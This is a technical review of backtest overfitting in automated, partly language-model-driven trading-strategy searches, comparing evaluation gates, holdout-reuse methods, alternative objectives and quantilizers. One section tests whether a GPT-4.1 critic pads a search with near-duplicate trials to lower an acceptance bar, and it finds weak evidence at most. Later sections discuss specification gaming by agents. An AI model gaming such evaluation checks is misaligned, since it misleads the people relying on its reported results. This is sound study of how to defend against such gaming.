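The spread is the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios tried so far. The count factor, K(N), is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws, calculated with the expected-maximum formula.

Suppose 30 trials have an average Sharpe ratio of zero and a spread of 0.4. K(30) is 2.07, so the bar is 2.07 × 0.4 = 0.83. The search then adds 30 trials that all score exactly zero. The sum of squared distances from the average stays the same, but the calculation now divides it by 59 instead of 29, so the spread falls to 0.4 × √(29/59) = 0.28. K(60) is 2.35, so the new bar is 2.35 × 0.28 = 0.66, about 21% lower. A strategy with a ratio of 0.75 would fail before the extra trials and pass after them, although they contain no information about that strategy.

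Gençay states the effect of a single added trial as a proposition. It assumes that the N existing trials have a spread above zero, that the new trial scores exactly their average, and that K(N) is close to √(2 ln N). Keeping only the largest terms gives:

change in ln(bar) ≈ −(1 ÷ 2N) × (1 − 1 ÷ ln N)

This is negative for three or more trials, or four or more with the exact count factor. At N = 30 the formula gives a fall of 1.2%, and the exact calculation gives 1.0%.

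After 30 trials, any new score within about 0.8 standard deviations of the average lowers the bar. If the scores are normally distributed, more than half of the trials in an ordinary search lower it, though the rest raise it by more in total. A falling bar is therefore not evidence that anything is gaming it.

### A minimum spread and a bar that never falls

The first of Gençay's two defences is a floor under the spread. He set it at 0.35, the tenth percentile of the spreads in his earlier searches. The second keeps the bar at the highest value it has ever reached. In the example they work like this:

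| Trials so far | No defence | Minimum spread of 0.35 | Bar that never falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 40, with 10 average ones added | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| 60, with 30 average ones added | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.83 |

The first ten padding trials lower the bar before the floor takes effect. After that, only the count factor changes, so more padding raises the bar. If the first 30 trials had a spread of 0.5 instead, the floor would take effect only after about 31 padding trials, by which point the bar would have fallen by a fifth.

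A simpler protection would be to take the spread from theory, as Dehkordi and colleagues did, because mediocre trials can't shrink a theoretical value.

If the bar can never fall, padding no longer helps a new candidate, but it can still protect an accepted one. The software rechecks the accepted candidate against the final bar when the search ends. Suppose the bar is 0.83 and the accepted candidate has a ratio of 0.90. If the next trial is an ambitious idea that scores −1.2, the spread widens and the bar rises permanently to 0.94, so the accepted candidate will fail the final check. A trial near the average would not have raised the bar. The search therefore has a mild incentive to fill its remaining budget with safe variations. Gençay acknowledges this but expects the effect to be limited, because padding uses up trials and can never produce a new best score.

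He also decided against replacing the number of trials with an estimate of how many were independent. Adding near-copies to the search lowers that estimate, so it would then lower both factors of the bar.

### What the gated searches accepted

Gençay ran 53 searches on the trading system from his August study, *What survives honest evaluation?*, using GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each search had a budget of 100 candidates. He fixed the protocol in advance and judged each search by the held-out Sharpe ratio of the strategy it selected, a measure that doesn't depend on the bar.

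| Setting | Ungated searches that reported a strategy | Their median held-out ratio | Gated searches that accepted one |
|---|---|---|---|
| American shares, GPT-4.1 | 5 of 5 | −0.22 | 1 of 5 |
| American shares, Claude Sonnet 5 | 5 of 5 | 0.38 | 0 of 5 |
| 39 funds, GPT-4.1 | 3 of 3 | −0.13 | 0 of 3 |
| American shares with company accounts, GPT-4.1 | 3 of 3 | 0.77 | 0 of 3 |
| Other stopping rules and feedback, both models | none run | – | 0 of 21 |

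Of the 37 gated searches, 36 certified no strategy, while all 16 ungated searches reported one. The 95% confidence interval for the held-out Sharpe ratio included zero in every search. The one certified strategy had a held-out ratio of 0.58, with an interval from −0.29 to 1.54.

Gençay concludes that the gate changed what the system reported but not what it found. That seems right, but the results are little help in judging whether the gate's refusals were correct. The intervals typically extended 0.9 on either side, so a strategy with a true ratio of 0.6 would usually have had an interval that included zero. He planted no strategies with a known advantage, so the experiment can't show how often the gate rejects a good one. Zheng did plant some, and found that a gate based on the deflated Sharpe ratio rejected most of the weaker ones. Gençay's gate may also have rejected good strategies in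 the company-accounts searches, which he added after fixing the protocol.

The threshold is also less strict in principle than the refusals suggest. A candidate only has to exceed the expected best score, which is equivalent to a deflated Sharpe ratio above 0.5 instead of 0.95. The winner of the August study would have passed, with 1.69 against a threshold of 1.21. If 100 independent candidates had no skill and their average Sharpe ratio was zero, the best would pass in over 40% of searches.

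The gated searches passed far less often because their trials were not independent. Gençay estimates that 100 trials contained only six to eight independent streams of returns, yet the bar was based on all 100. Using an effective count would have lowered the bar by 0.19 to 0.36. The searches also used the same data, and Claude often selected identical strategies in different runs, so 36 refusals are much weaker evidence than 36 independent tests would be.

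### Scripted padding and unprompted duplicates

The proposition shows that padding can lower the bar. To measure by how much, Gençay used a script, not a language model, to insert 30 near-average candidates after trial 30 in each of 12 recorded sequences of real trials.

The padding lowered the bar by a median of 0.18 without a defence and by 0.05 with the minimum spread. Afterwards, a new candidate passed the undefended bar in four of the 12 sequences, compared with one sequence under the minimum spread and one under the bar that can't fall. In one sequence tested with different amounts of padding, the undefended bar fell by 0.11 with 15 padding trials and by 0.24 with 45.

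Gençay also tested whether a language model would pad its trials without being told to. Each system has a critic that reads the results and advises on the next candidate. In some searches he showed the critic only the raw results, and in others he added the bar and the candidate's distance from it. He then counted near-duplicates, candidates whose returns had a correlation of at least 0.95 with those of an earlier trial.

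| What the critic saw | Type of bar | Median share of near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Raw results | can fall | 0.65 |
| Results and the bar | can fall | 0.69 |
| Results and the bar | never falls | 0.64 |

As Gençay had thought possible, the share rose when the critic could see a bar that padding would lower, and the increase disappeared when padding couldn't help. But he calls this his weakest result. Each figure is the median of three searches with GPT-4.1, and the rise amounts to about four candidates in 100. The difference was zero with a correlation cut-off of 0.90, and 0.01 with a cut-off of 0.99.

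Near-duplicates are also only an indirect measure of padding. They made up 62% of the trials even in the ungated GPT-4.1 searches on American shares, which had no bar to lower. A near-copy of an unusually good strategy would also score far above the average and raise the bar. The experiment therefore gives no good reason to think a model discovered the trick.

### Stopping when the bar overtakes the best score

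A bar inside the search can also determine when the search stops. Gençay's main rule ends the search once the bar has been at or above the best score for three trials in a row. The three searches that used this rule stopped after eight or nine trials and certified nothing. The full searches ran about 103 trials and also certified nothing. Stopping early cut the cost of a search from $1.80 to about $0.10.

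Stopping early also made the scripted padding ineffective, because the rule ended the search before trial 30 in every sequence. Replaying the recorded searches with different settings gave similar results. Even when the rule waited for five trials in a row, the longest search stopped after 18 candidates.

With the minimum spread, the bar after eight trials is at least 0.51. A search that hasn't found a strategy that good by then will soon stop, even if it would have found an excellent one on its fiftieth attempt. Stopping early misses nothing if there is no good strategy to find, but the experiment can't measure how much it misses when there is one.

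A second rule gave the search a starting balance of 100 units, deducted one for each trial and added 20 whenever a candidate passed the bar. In principle padding could recover the units it used, since a lower bar brings more rewards and therefore more trials. In the scripted test it always used more units than it brought in. The rule didn't save any trials either. All three searches received one reward, for a candidate that later failed the final check, and ran to the full budget.

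### Limiting what a search learns from held-out data

Gençay's bar depends on the number of trials, but not on how the search uses their scores. Suppose 100 independent strategies have no skill, and each has a five-year backtest. About 50 of them will have a positive Sharpe ratio, with an average of 0.36. If the search tries an equal mix of those 50, most of their risk cancels out and the mix scores about 0.36 × √50, or 2.5. The bar is about 1.3 even after counting the mix as another trial, so the mix passes easily, although its true ratio is still zero. The same effect can raise the score of an ensemble built on validation scores, but by much less when the candidates are near-copies.

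*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes this trick as an attack on machine-learning competitions. A contestant submits random guesses, keeps those that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. If the leaderboard shows every score, its error can grow with the square root of the number of submissions.

One remedy is to return only a pass or fail for each candidate tested on a held-out window, and to end the search at the first pass. Every earlier result is then a fail, so the held-out data can't steer the search towards lucky candidates, and an ordinary correction for the number of tests is valid. To keep the overall risk of a false pass at 5% across 100 candidates, each candidate's Sharpe ratio must exceed 3.3 standard errors. In a four-year window that means a Sharpe ratio of 1.65, compared with 0.82 for a single candidate.

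*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) develops this idea into a reusable holdout. The analyst can examine the training data freely but can reach the held-out data only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. For each statistic the analyst requests, such as a model's accuracy, Thresholdout compares the values on the two datasets. If they are close, it returns the training value, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out data. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the held-out value with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

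With enough data, every answer is accurate to within a chosen margin with high probability, even if the analyst bases each question on earlier answers. The total number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, but the number that expose overfitting can grow only slightly more slowly than the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) describes a later alternative that gives only yes-or-no answers and handles more kinds of hypothesis.

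Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on random data with 10,000 attributes and 10,000 rows in each dataset. When they used an ordinary held-out set to help choose 500 attributes, the reported accuracy was over 63%, although the true accuracy was 50%. Thresholdout prevented this overstatement. In a second test, where 20 of the attributes carried a weak real signal, they still found a good classifier with Thresholdout.

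The Ladder, Blum and Hardt's remedy, is simpler. It shows a new score, rounded, only if that score beats the contestant's previous best by a set amount, and otherwise repeats the previous best. On average, only about five of 100 random strategies would set a new record, so a contestant has far fewer lucky results to combine. The error in the best score grows only slowly with the number of submissions. On 1,785 real entries to a Kaggle contest, the Ladder produced nearly the same ranking as the usual leaderboard, which suggests it does little harm when contestants aren't overfitting much.

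Halving the Ladder's error bound takes about eight times as much data, compared with four times for an ordinary average. In *Climbing a shaky ladder*, Hardt (2017) found an attack that biases the original method and proposed a version with added noise that needs a little under six times as much data to halve the bound. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) reports that the data required grow in proportion to the number of accounts one contestant holds. Running several searches on the same held-out window could cause a similar problem.

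Both guarantees are far too weak for a daily backtest. With 100 submissions, five years of data and a step of ten percentage points, the Ladder's bound allows the best accuracy to be wrong by about 30 points. Thresholdout's formula would require about 1.4 million observations to keep 100 answers within ten points, even with a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues say that their constants aren't meant for direct use, and Thresholdout worked in their experiment with much less data. But the proofs for both methods assume that observations are independent, which daily returns are not fully, and that the score is an average of values between fixed limits, which a Sharpe ratio is not.

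Gençay gave the critic Ladder-style feedback in three searches, with a step of 0.10. The share of near-duplicates was 0.64, and the searches certified nothing. The step was probably too small to hide much luck. If two strategies' returns have a correlation of 0.95, the difference between their five-year Sharpe ratios has a standard error of about 0.14, which is larger than the step.

### Counting only later returns

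*Can We Stop the Backtest Yet?* (Benhamou, Ohana and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gate that evaluates each candidate only on returns from after its registration. The search can use earlier data to design the candidate but not to approve it, so raising the candidate's score on that data doesn't by itself help it pass.

Each candidate starts with one unit of imaginary money. Each day, the gate bets part of it that the strategy's return after costs will be positive. If the strategy has no advantage, the money doesn't grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 480 units is at most one in 480. With 24 candidates, the chance that any useless one reaches 480 is at most 24 ÷ 480, or 5%, however often anyone checks. More generally, each candidate receives a share of a fixed error budget, such as this 5%, when it registers, and a smaller share means a higher target. Near-copies use up the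 budget and can't lower another candidate's target.

In 3,000 simulations, an agent picked candidates by their past scores from a set with no skill. Repeated ordinary tests approved at least one in 93% of the simulations, compared with 1.8% for the gate. Benhamou and colleagues also planted real advantages in a separate test based on market data from 2015 to 2026:

| Planted return before costs, per year | Share detected | Median time when detected |
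|---|---|---|
| 4.8% | 0% | – |
| 9.6% | 8% | 10.2 years |
| 14.4% | 70% | 9.2 years |
| 28.8% | 100% | 4.2 years |

The gate is therefore very safe but slow, and most investors would not wait nine years. None of the 24 calendar-based rules passed it on their real returns, and the most any of them reached was 1.93 units.

The gate's guarantee also applies to a modified return, because the gate caps very large gains and losses to keep the bets bounded. Suppose it caps both at 2%, and a strategy gains 0.05% on most days but loses 60% about once in 1,000 days. The strategy loses money on average, but its average capped return is positive, so the gate could approve it without violating the guarantee.

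## Would a different objective be harder to game?

A gate tests strategies that a search has found by maximising an ordinary Sharpe ratio. Another approach is to change what the search maximises. The user can add terms and constraints that lower the scores of fragile strategies, or limit how strongly the search favours high scores. Some of these changes make backtests less inflated, but there is much less evidence that they lead to better investments.

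### The GT-Score

Sheppert (2026), in *The GT-Score*, combines several tests of a trading strategy into one number for the search to maximise:

GT-Score = μ × ln(z) × r² ÷ σ_d

Here μ is the average return per trade, and σ_d is the downside deviation, which measures the size of the losses and ignores variation among the gains. The r² term rewards consistent returns and penalises profits that come from a few outlying trades. The z term counts how many standard errors separate the strategy's average return from that of buying and holding:

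z = (μ − μ_m) ÷ (σ ÷ √N)

In this formula, μ_m is the average return from buying and holding, σ is the standard deviation of the strategy's returns, and N is the number of trades. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so a strategy gets a positive score only if z exceeds 1. The logarithm also stops high values from dominating, since raising z from 4 to 16 only doubles that term. If z is below 1, the software replaces the formula with a penalty. It also heavily penalises any setting that produces fewer than 50 trades, because z is unreliable in small samples. This minimum would exclude the earlier strategy that had a ratio of 10 from three trades.

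The requirement that z exceed 1 is lenient, and it doesn't depend on the number of trials. A strategy that only matches the benchmark has a 16% chance of meeting it. Sheppert's searches each tried 25 settings, and the chance that at least one of 25 independent strategies of this kind passes is about 99%.

The GT-Score also can't detect a crash that is missing from the data. The crash-prone strategy described earlier gains about 1% a month until it loses 60%. If it trades once a month, it makes 60 trades in five years, enough to pass the minimum. Against a benchmark that earns 0.67% a month, a record without a crash has a z of about 5 and a tiny downside deviation, so it scores very high. A sound strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1, earning 1.15% a month with a standard deviation of 4%, has a z of only 0.93, so the GT-Score penalises it.

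### What the GT-Score achieved on 50 stocks

Sheppert compared the GT-Score with three other objectives on daily prices of 50 large American companies from 2010 to 2024. The searches tuned three well-known trading rules. Each search used four years of data for training, and Sheppert tested its choice on the following two years, after a gap of 30 days. He repeated this for nine overlapping periods:

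| Objective | Average training return | Average validation return | Validation ÷ training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GT-Score | 50.7% | 18.5% | 0.365 |
| Sharpe ratio | 95.2% | 17.1% | 0.180 |
| Sortino ratio | 99.9% | 18.6% | 0.186 |
| Total profit | 100.9% | 19.0% | 0.188 |

The paper's main result is that the last column, which Sheppert calls the generalisation ratio, was 98% higher for the GT-Score than the average for the other objectives. Almost all of this came from the GT-Score's training return, which was 49% lower than the others' average. Its validation return was about the same as their average of 18.2%. With the others' training return, the GT-Score's ratio would have been 0.19.

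The generalisation ratio is therefore also a proxy, and it is easy to raise without helping the investor. Choosing a setting at random would remove selection luck from the training return and probably raise the ratio, even if the validation return fell. The ratio also seems to compare total returns over periods of different lengths. A strategy that earned a steady 10% a year would gain 46.4% in four years and 21% in two, so its ratio would be only 0.45.

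A less inflated backtest is still useful, because a user who sees a return of 50.7% will be less disappointed than one who sees 100%. But the user could get much the same benefit by maximising profit and then discounting the result.

In a second experiment, Sheppert ran each search with 15 random seeds. The GT-Score again had the highest generalisation ratio, 0.183 against about 0.117, but the lowest average return on the test data: 43.6%, compared with 46.3% for the Sharpe ratio and 49.5% for total profit. He considers the lower return acceptable in exchange for reliability. The difference from total profit has a t-statistic of −5.2, but the calculation assumes that repeated searches on the same stocks and dates are independent. If the 15 runs were identical, the t-statistic would shrink to about −1.3. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think the GT-Score is better or worse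 for the investor.

These returns also leave out trading costs. The strategies chosen by the GT-Score averaged 32.4 trades in the test period, compared with about 21 for the others. At 0.10% for each purchase and each sale, the extra trades would reduce the return by another 2.3 percentage points. Sheppert found that costs up to this level left the order of the objectives largely unchanged, but the GT-Score already had the lowest return.

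The paper doesn't test the terms of the formula separately, so the 50-trade minimum alone might explain much of the lower training return. The returns are also probably too high under every objective, because Sheppert seems to have selected the companies with hindsight, by their recent market value.

### A loss that rewards small positions

Khubiyev, Semenov and colleagues (2026), in *Finance-Grounded Optimization For Algorithmic Trading*, trained neural networks to trade 61 cryptocurrencies using losses based on profit, drawdown (the fall from an earlier peak) and the Sharpe ratio. For the last of these, they replaced the standard deviation with the variance to make training more stable:

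score = average profit ÷ (variance of profit + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. This score depends on the size of the positions, although Khubiyev and colleagues say that it doesn't and that a network could therefore take enormous positions without penalty. Their claim is true of the Sharpe ratio, which divides the average profit by the standard deviation, but their formula divides it by the variance. Multiplying every position by c multiplies the average profit by c, the standard deviation by c and the variance by c². The Sharpe ratio therefore stays the same, while their score is divided by c. Halving the positions doubles the score, as long as ε is negligible.

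The table shows this for a strategy with an average daily profit of 0.1% and a standard deviation of 1%, taking ε as 0.00000001:

| Position size | Average ÷ standard deviation | Score with variance and ε |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 99 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 500 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 99 |

The score peaks where the variance equals ε, so a network that could set its own position size would shrink its positions to a hundredth of their original size without getting any better at trading.

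The researchers also rescale the portfolio to meet a size limit. If the rescaling fixes the size exactly, shrinking the positions does not raise the score, but the score still ranks strategies differently from the Sharpe ratio. For example, a strategy that earns 0.05% a day with a standard deviation of 0.5% scores 20. One that earns 0.15% with a standard deviation of 1% scores 15, although its Sharpe ratio is 50% higher.

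To fix the supposed problem, the paper multiplies the score by the average gap between the network's positions and the actual returns, which is meant to penalise inaccurate predictions. As printed, the formula rewards inaccuracy when the strategy is profitable, because a larger gap raises the score that the network maximises. When positions are much larger than returns, the gap also grows with position size and cancels the factor of 1/c, so the modified score does not depend on position size. A chart in the paper shows the reverse, with the original score flat and the modified one rising. A standard deviation in the denominator would produce that pattern, so the code may not match the printed formula.

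*Decision-Induced Ranking Explains Prediction Inflation and Excessive Turnover in SPO-Based Portfolio Optimization* (2026) describes a related problem in a training method that judges forecasts by the portfolios they lead to. The forecasts spread far more widely than actual returns, and the portfolios traded heavily. Clipping the extreme forecasts brought them back to a realistic range. Rescaling the forecasts also limited their size but kept their ranking within each period.

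### A penalty for trading too much or too little

Khubiyev and colleagues also added a penalty on turnover, the share of the portfolio that changes each day. An ordinary turnover penalty can push a network towards never trading, so theirs applies only outside a chosen band:

penalty = λ × [max(0, turnover − 1.0) + max(0, 0.3 − turnover)]

The network incurs no penalty if it replaces between 30% and 100% of the portfolio a day. The lower limit is questionable because it penalises a strategy for keeping its trading costs low. If trading costs 0.05% of the value traded, replacing 30% of a portfolio every day would cost about 5.5% a year.

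The table gives Sharpe ratios on the test data, with and without the penalty. The first two columns are for single LSTM networks, and the last two are for networks that combined 20 existing signals into a portfolio:

| Training loss | Single network | With penalty | Portfolio | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of drawdown | 1.76 | −0.45 | 3.85 | 7.69 |
| Average ÷ variance | 1.36 | 0.76 | 5.74 | 6.07 |
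| Profit | 0.15 | 0.13 | 5.35 | 4.06 |
| Squared error | −0.46 | −1.43 | 1.02 | 6.14 |

The paper says that controlling turnover helped most of the learned strategies. For single networks, however, the band penalty lowered the Sharpe ratio for nine of the 12 losses tested with and without it. The penalty also failed to keep turnover inside the band. All 15 single networks trained with it had turnover below 30% on the test data, and most were around 4%.

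The penalty raised the portfolios' ratio for three of the four losses. Squared error with the penalty beat the variance-based financial loss without it, which weakens the paper's case that the choice of loss is what matters.

The results don't include trading costs. The best portfolio, with a ratio of 7.69, replaced about 110% of its holdings a day and earned 6.7% in total. At 0.05% of the value traded, costs would have used up that profit in about 120 days. Khubiyev and colleagues acknowledge that costs would substantially lower the highest ratios, but think the ranking is still informative because every method was tested under the same assumptions. Since turnover ranged from 43% to 129% a day, costs could easily change the ranking.

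The comparison between single networks is also uncertain. The paper lists 58 strategies, and the highest Sharpe ratio, 2.10, came from an ordinary linear regression. The researchers discount that result because the strategy traded heavily and had large losses over the full history. The dataset covers only three and a half years, including the training period. Even two years of test data would leave a standard error of about 0.7 in each Sharpe ratio, so the gap between 1.76 and 1.36 could easily be luck.

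### Constraints and several objectives at once

A constraint works best when it corrects a specific omission in the backtest. Trading costs are the clearest example. Lim and colleagues' LSTM could make money at high trading costs only after they accounted for those costs during training. A minimum number of trades is another example.

A limit on drawdown also accounts for the order of the returns and the size of the positions, which the Sharpe ratio ignores. A volatility limit also restricts position size. The investment firm Hull Tactical used one in a Kaggle contest in which entrants chose each day how much to invest in the S&P 500, from nothing to twice their capital. Hull Tactical's *What’s the Point of Kaggle?* (2025) says that the contest's metrics reflect real investing constraints. According to *S&P 500 Betting with Transformers*, an entrant's account, the volatility limit was 120%,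 presumably of the index's volatility, and the score was a modified Sharpe ratio that penalised volatility and excessive losses. The entrant's network, trained on a simpler Sharpe loss, scored 1.40 on the test data, slightly below the market's 1.42. One entry can't show whether the penalties made the score harder to game.

A minimum accuracy would exclude strategies whose profit depends on a few large moves, but it would also exclude models that are good at predicting those moves. It also provides little protection against selection luck, because a lucky model tends to have high accuracy as well as high profit. If all moves are the same size, the best of 100 models without skill has an expected Sharpe ratio of 1.13 over five years, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 53.5%. That model would pass a minimum of 52%, while a model with a true accuracy of 53% would fail about a quarter of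 the time.

Adding more constraints helps only if an exploit that passes one is likely to fail another. The crash-prone strategy with a clean record passes them all. It makes 60 trades, pays little in costs, has almost no drawdown or volatility, and makes money in about 98% of months. The manipulation-proof measure has the same problem, because all of these scores are calculated from data that doesn't include the crash.

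How a search combines several metrics also matters. FinRL Contest's *Task 1* ranks entrants on each of several metrics, including total return, Sharpe ratio and maximum drawdown, and takes the geometric mean of the ranks. With those three metrics alone, an entrant who came first on return and Sharpe ratio but hundredth on drawdown would have a mean rank of 4.6, better than an entrant who came fifth on everything. A strict drawdown limit would rule out the first entrant regardless of their other results. Ranking can also change entrants' goals, and *M6 Investment Challenge* (2024) examines how a contest's format might lead teams to pursue something other than the highest Sharpe ratio.

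### Stopping early and capping the score

The user can limit how much the search optimises the score instead of designing a better one. The early stopping built into AutoML tools usually doesn't do this, because it still keeps the version with the best validation metric. The limit has to depend on something other than that metric, such as a fixed number of trials or the distance from a trusted starting point.

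*Financial Numerical Prediction and Allocation as Token Generation* (2026) trains a language model to divide money among five funds and rewards it with the Sharpe ratio over the next 21 trading days. An annualised ratio measured over 21 days has a standard error of about 3.5, so the reward is mostly noise. The system therefore penalises allocations that move away from a reference policy, called the anchor, and stops an update early if the model's behaviour changes too much. In 2024 the model reached 1.564, apparently a Sharpe ratio, against 1.407 for the anchor. One year is too short to tell whether the difference reflects skill.

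Another method is to stop rewarding scores above a certain level. *A Learnable Wavelet Transformer for Long-Short Equity Trading and Risk-Adjusted Return Optimization* (2026) caps the Sharpe term in its loss at an annualised value of 3. *ARTEMIS* (2026) adds a penalty when a network's own estimates imply an implausible Sharpe ratio, but it suggests a daily threshold of 2, which is about 32 when annualised. A threshold that high would catch only absurd errors, like the planted strategy in Gençay's study that used the next day's returns.

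A cap on the score works only if it is low enough for ordinary candidates to reach. In the earlier exploit example, 1% of candidates score 3 but have a true ratio of −0.5, while the others have scores centred on zero. A cap of 3 changes nothing in that example. With a cap of 1 and 1,000 trials, about 32 ordinary candidates and ten exploits tie for first place. Picking one of them at random gives an expected true ratio of 0.16, compared with −0.50 for picking the highest uncapped score.

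CrunchDAO, which runs market-prediction contests, once used a relative cap that gave everyone above the 90th percentile in a round the same score of +1, to give entrants less reason to submit overfitted models. The final ranking averaged the last 12 rounds, so one very good round could not make up for several poor ones. In a model search, a cap like this leaves the top tenth tied, so the user needs another way to choose among them, and a second metric used for that purpose would become a target too.

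### Choosing at random from the top

Jessica Taylor, who worked at the AI safety institute MIRI, proposed "quantilizers" in a paper for a 2016 workshop. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), explains that a quantiliser ranks the options in a base distribution by score and picks at random from a chosen top fraction. The base distribution might be the actions that people would ordinarily take. In a model search, it could be the settings that a random search tries.

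In the exploit example, all the exploits fall in the top tenth and make up a tenth of it. The rest are the best 9.1% of the ordinary candidates, whose average true ratio is 0.30. The expected result is 0.9 × 0.30 − 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.22. This barely changes once the search is large, because more trials don't change the share of exploits in the top tenth. The fraction the user chooses matters much more:

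| Random choice from | Share of exploits | Expected true ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Top half | 2% | 0.12 |
| Top fifth | 5% | 0.20 |
| Top tenth | 10% | 0.22 |
| Top 5% | 20% | 0.19 |
| Top 2% | 50% | −0.03 |
| Top 1% | 100% | −0.50 |

By comparison, taking the highest score gives 0.19 after ten trials and −0.50 after 1,000, so a random choice from the top tenth is only slightly better than a very short search. If there were no exploits, the random choice would do worse than taking the highest of 1,000 scores, giving 0.29 instead of 0.54.

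An investor can also split the money equally among the whole top tenth, which Taylor's agent may not be able to do. If the strategies are equally volatile, this earns the same expected return as a random choice but with less risk. With ten strategies whose returns are unrelated, the true ratio would rise from 0.22 to about 0.7. The gain would be much smaller for the near-copies that a real search tends to produce.

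Taylor proved that a random choice from the top tenth has at most ten times the expected harm of a random choice from the whole base distribution. In the example, the harm from picking an exploit is 3.5, the amount by which its true ratio falls below its score. A random choice from all candidates picks an exploit 1% of the time, so the expected harm from exploits is 0.035. For the top tenth it is 0.35, exactly ten times as much. For the top 1%, the limit is 100 times as much, or 3.5, which allows every choice to be an exploit.

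Carey (2019) shows in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that the guarantee depends on the direction of the score's errors. Quantilising gives the best guarantee when the score can understate true performance only by a limited amount. If the score can understate performance without limit but overstate it only by a limited amount, either maximising the score or imitating the base distribution gives a better guarantee. If neither error is limited, only imitation has a guarantee. A measured Sharpe ratio can be too low as well as too high, so the theory covers an exploit's hidden losses better than it covers ordinary noise.

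Carey also tested quantilisers in three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed scores. In one, a hopping robot was supposed to move forward but was scored on leaning forward, and the agent that maximised this score leaned over and fell. Quantilisers imitated only the highest-scoring human demonstrations. They beat the maximising agent in all three tasks, but the only one that clearly beat imitation of all the demonstrations was a quantiliser in the hopping task that used just the top 1%. In the other two tasks, including the only one with a theoretical guarantee, quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation.

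Repeated choices also weaken the protection. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilisers do badly in repeated games. In the exploit example, an investor who makes ten independent choices from the top tenth has a 65% chance of picking at least one exploit.

The result of 0.22 also depends on exploits making up only 1% of the base distribution. The expected result rises to 0.28 if they make up 0.1% and falls to about zero if they make up 4%. At 10% or more, every candidate in the top tenth is an exploit. The base distribution must also stay fixed during the search. A Bayesian or evolutionary search can drift towards exploits, so choosing at random from its trials offers less protection.

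There is some reason to expect serious failures to be rare in human demonstrations. *when to use quantilization* argues that teachers may leave some possible failures out of a score, but should not leave out mistakes that they often make themselves. There is no similar reason to expect failures to be rare among randomly chosen trading models. If half of the candidates use one leaked data column, half may be exploits, and a random choice from the top tenth will almost certainly be one of them.
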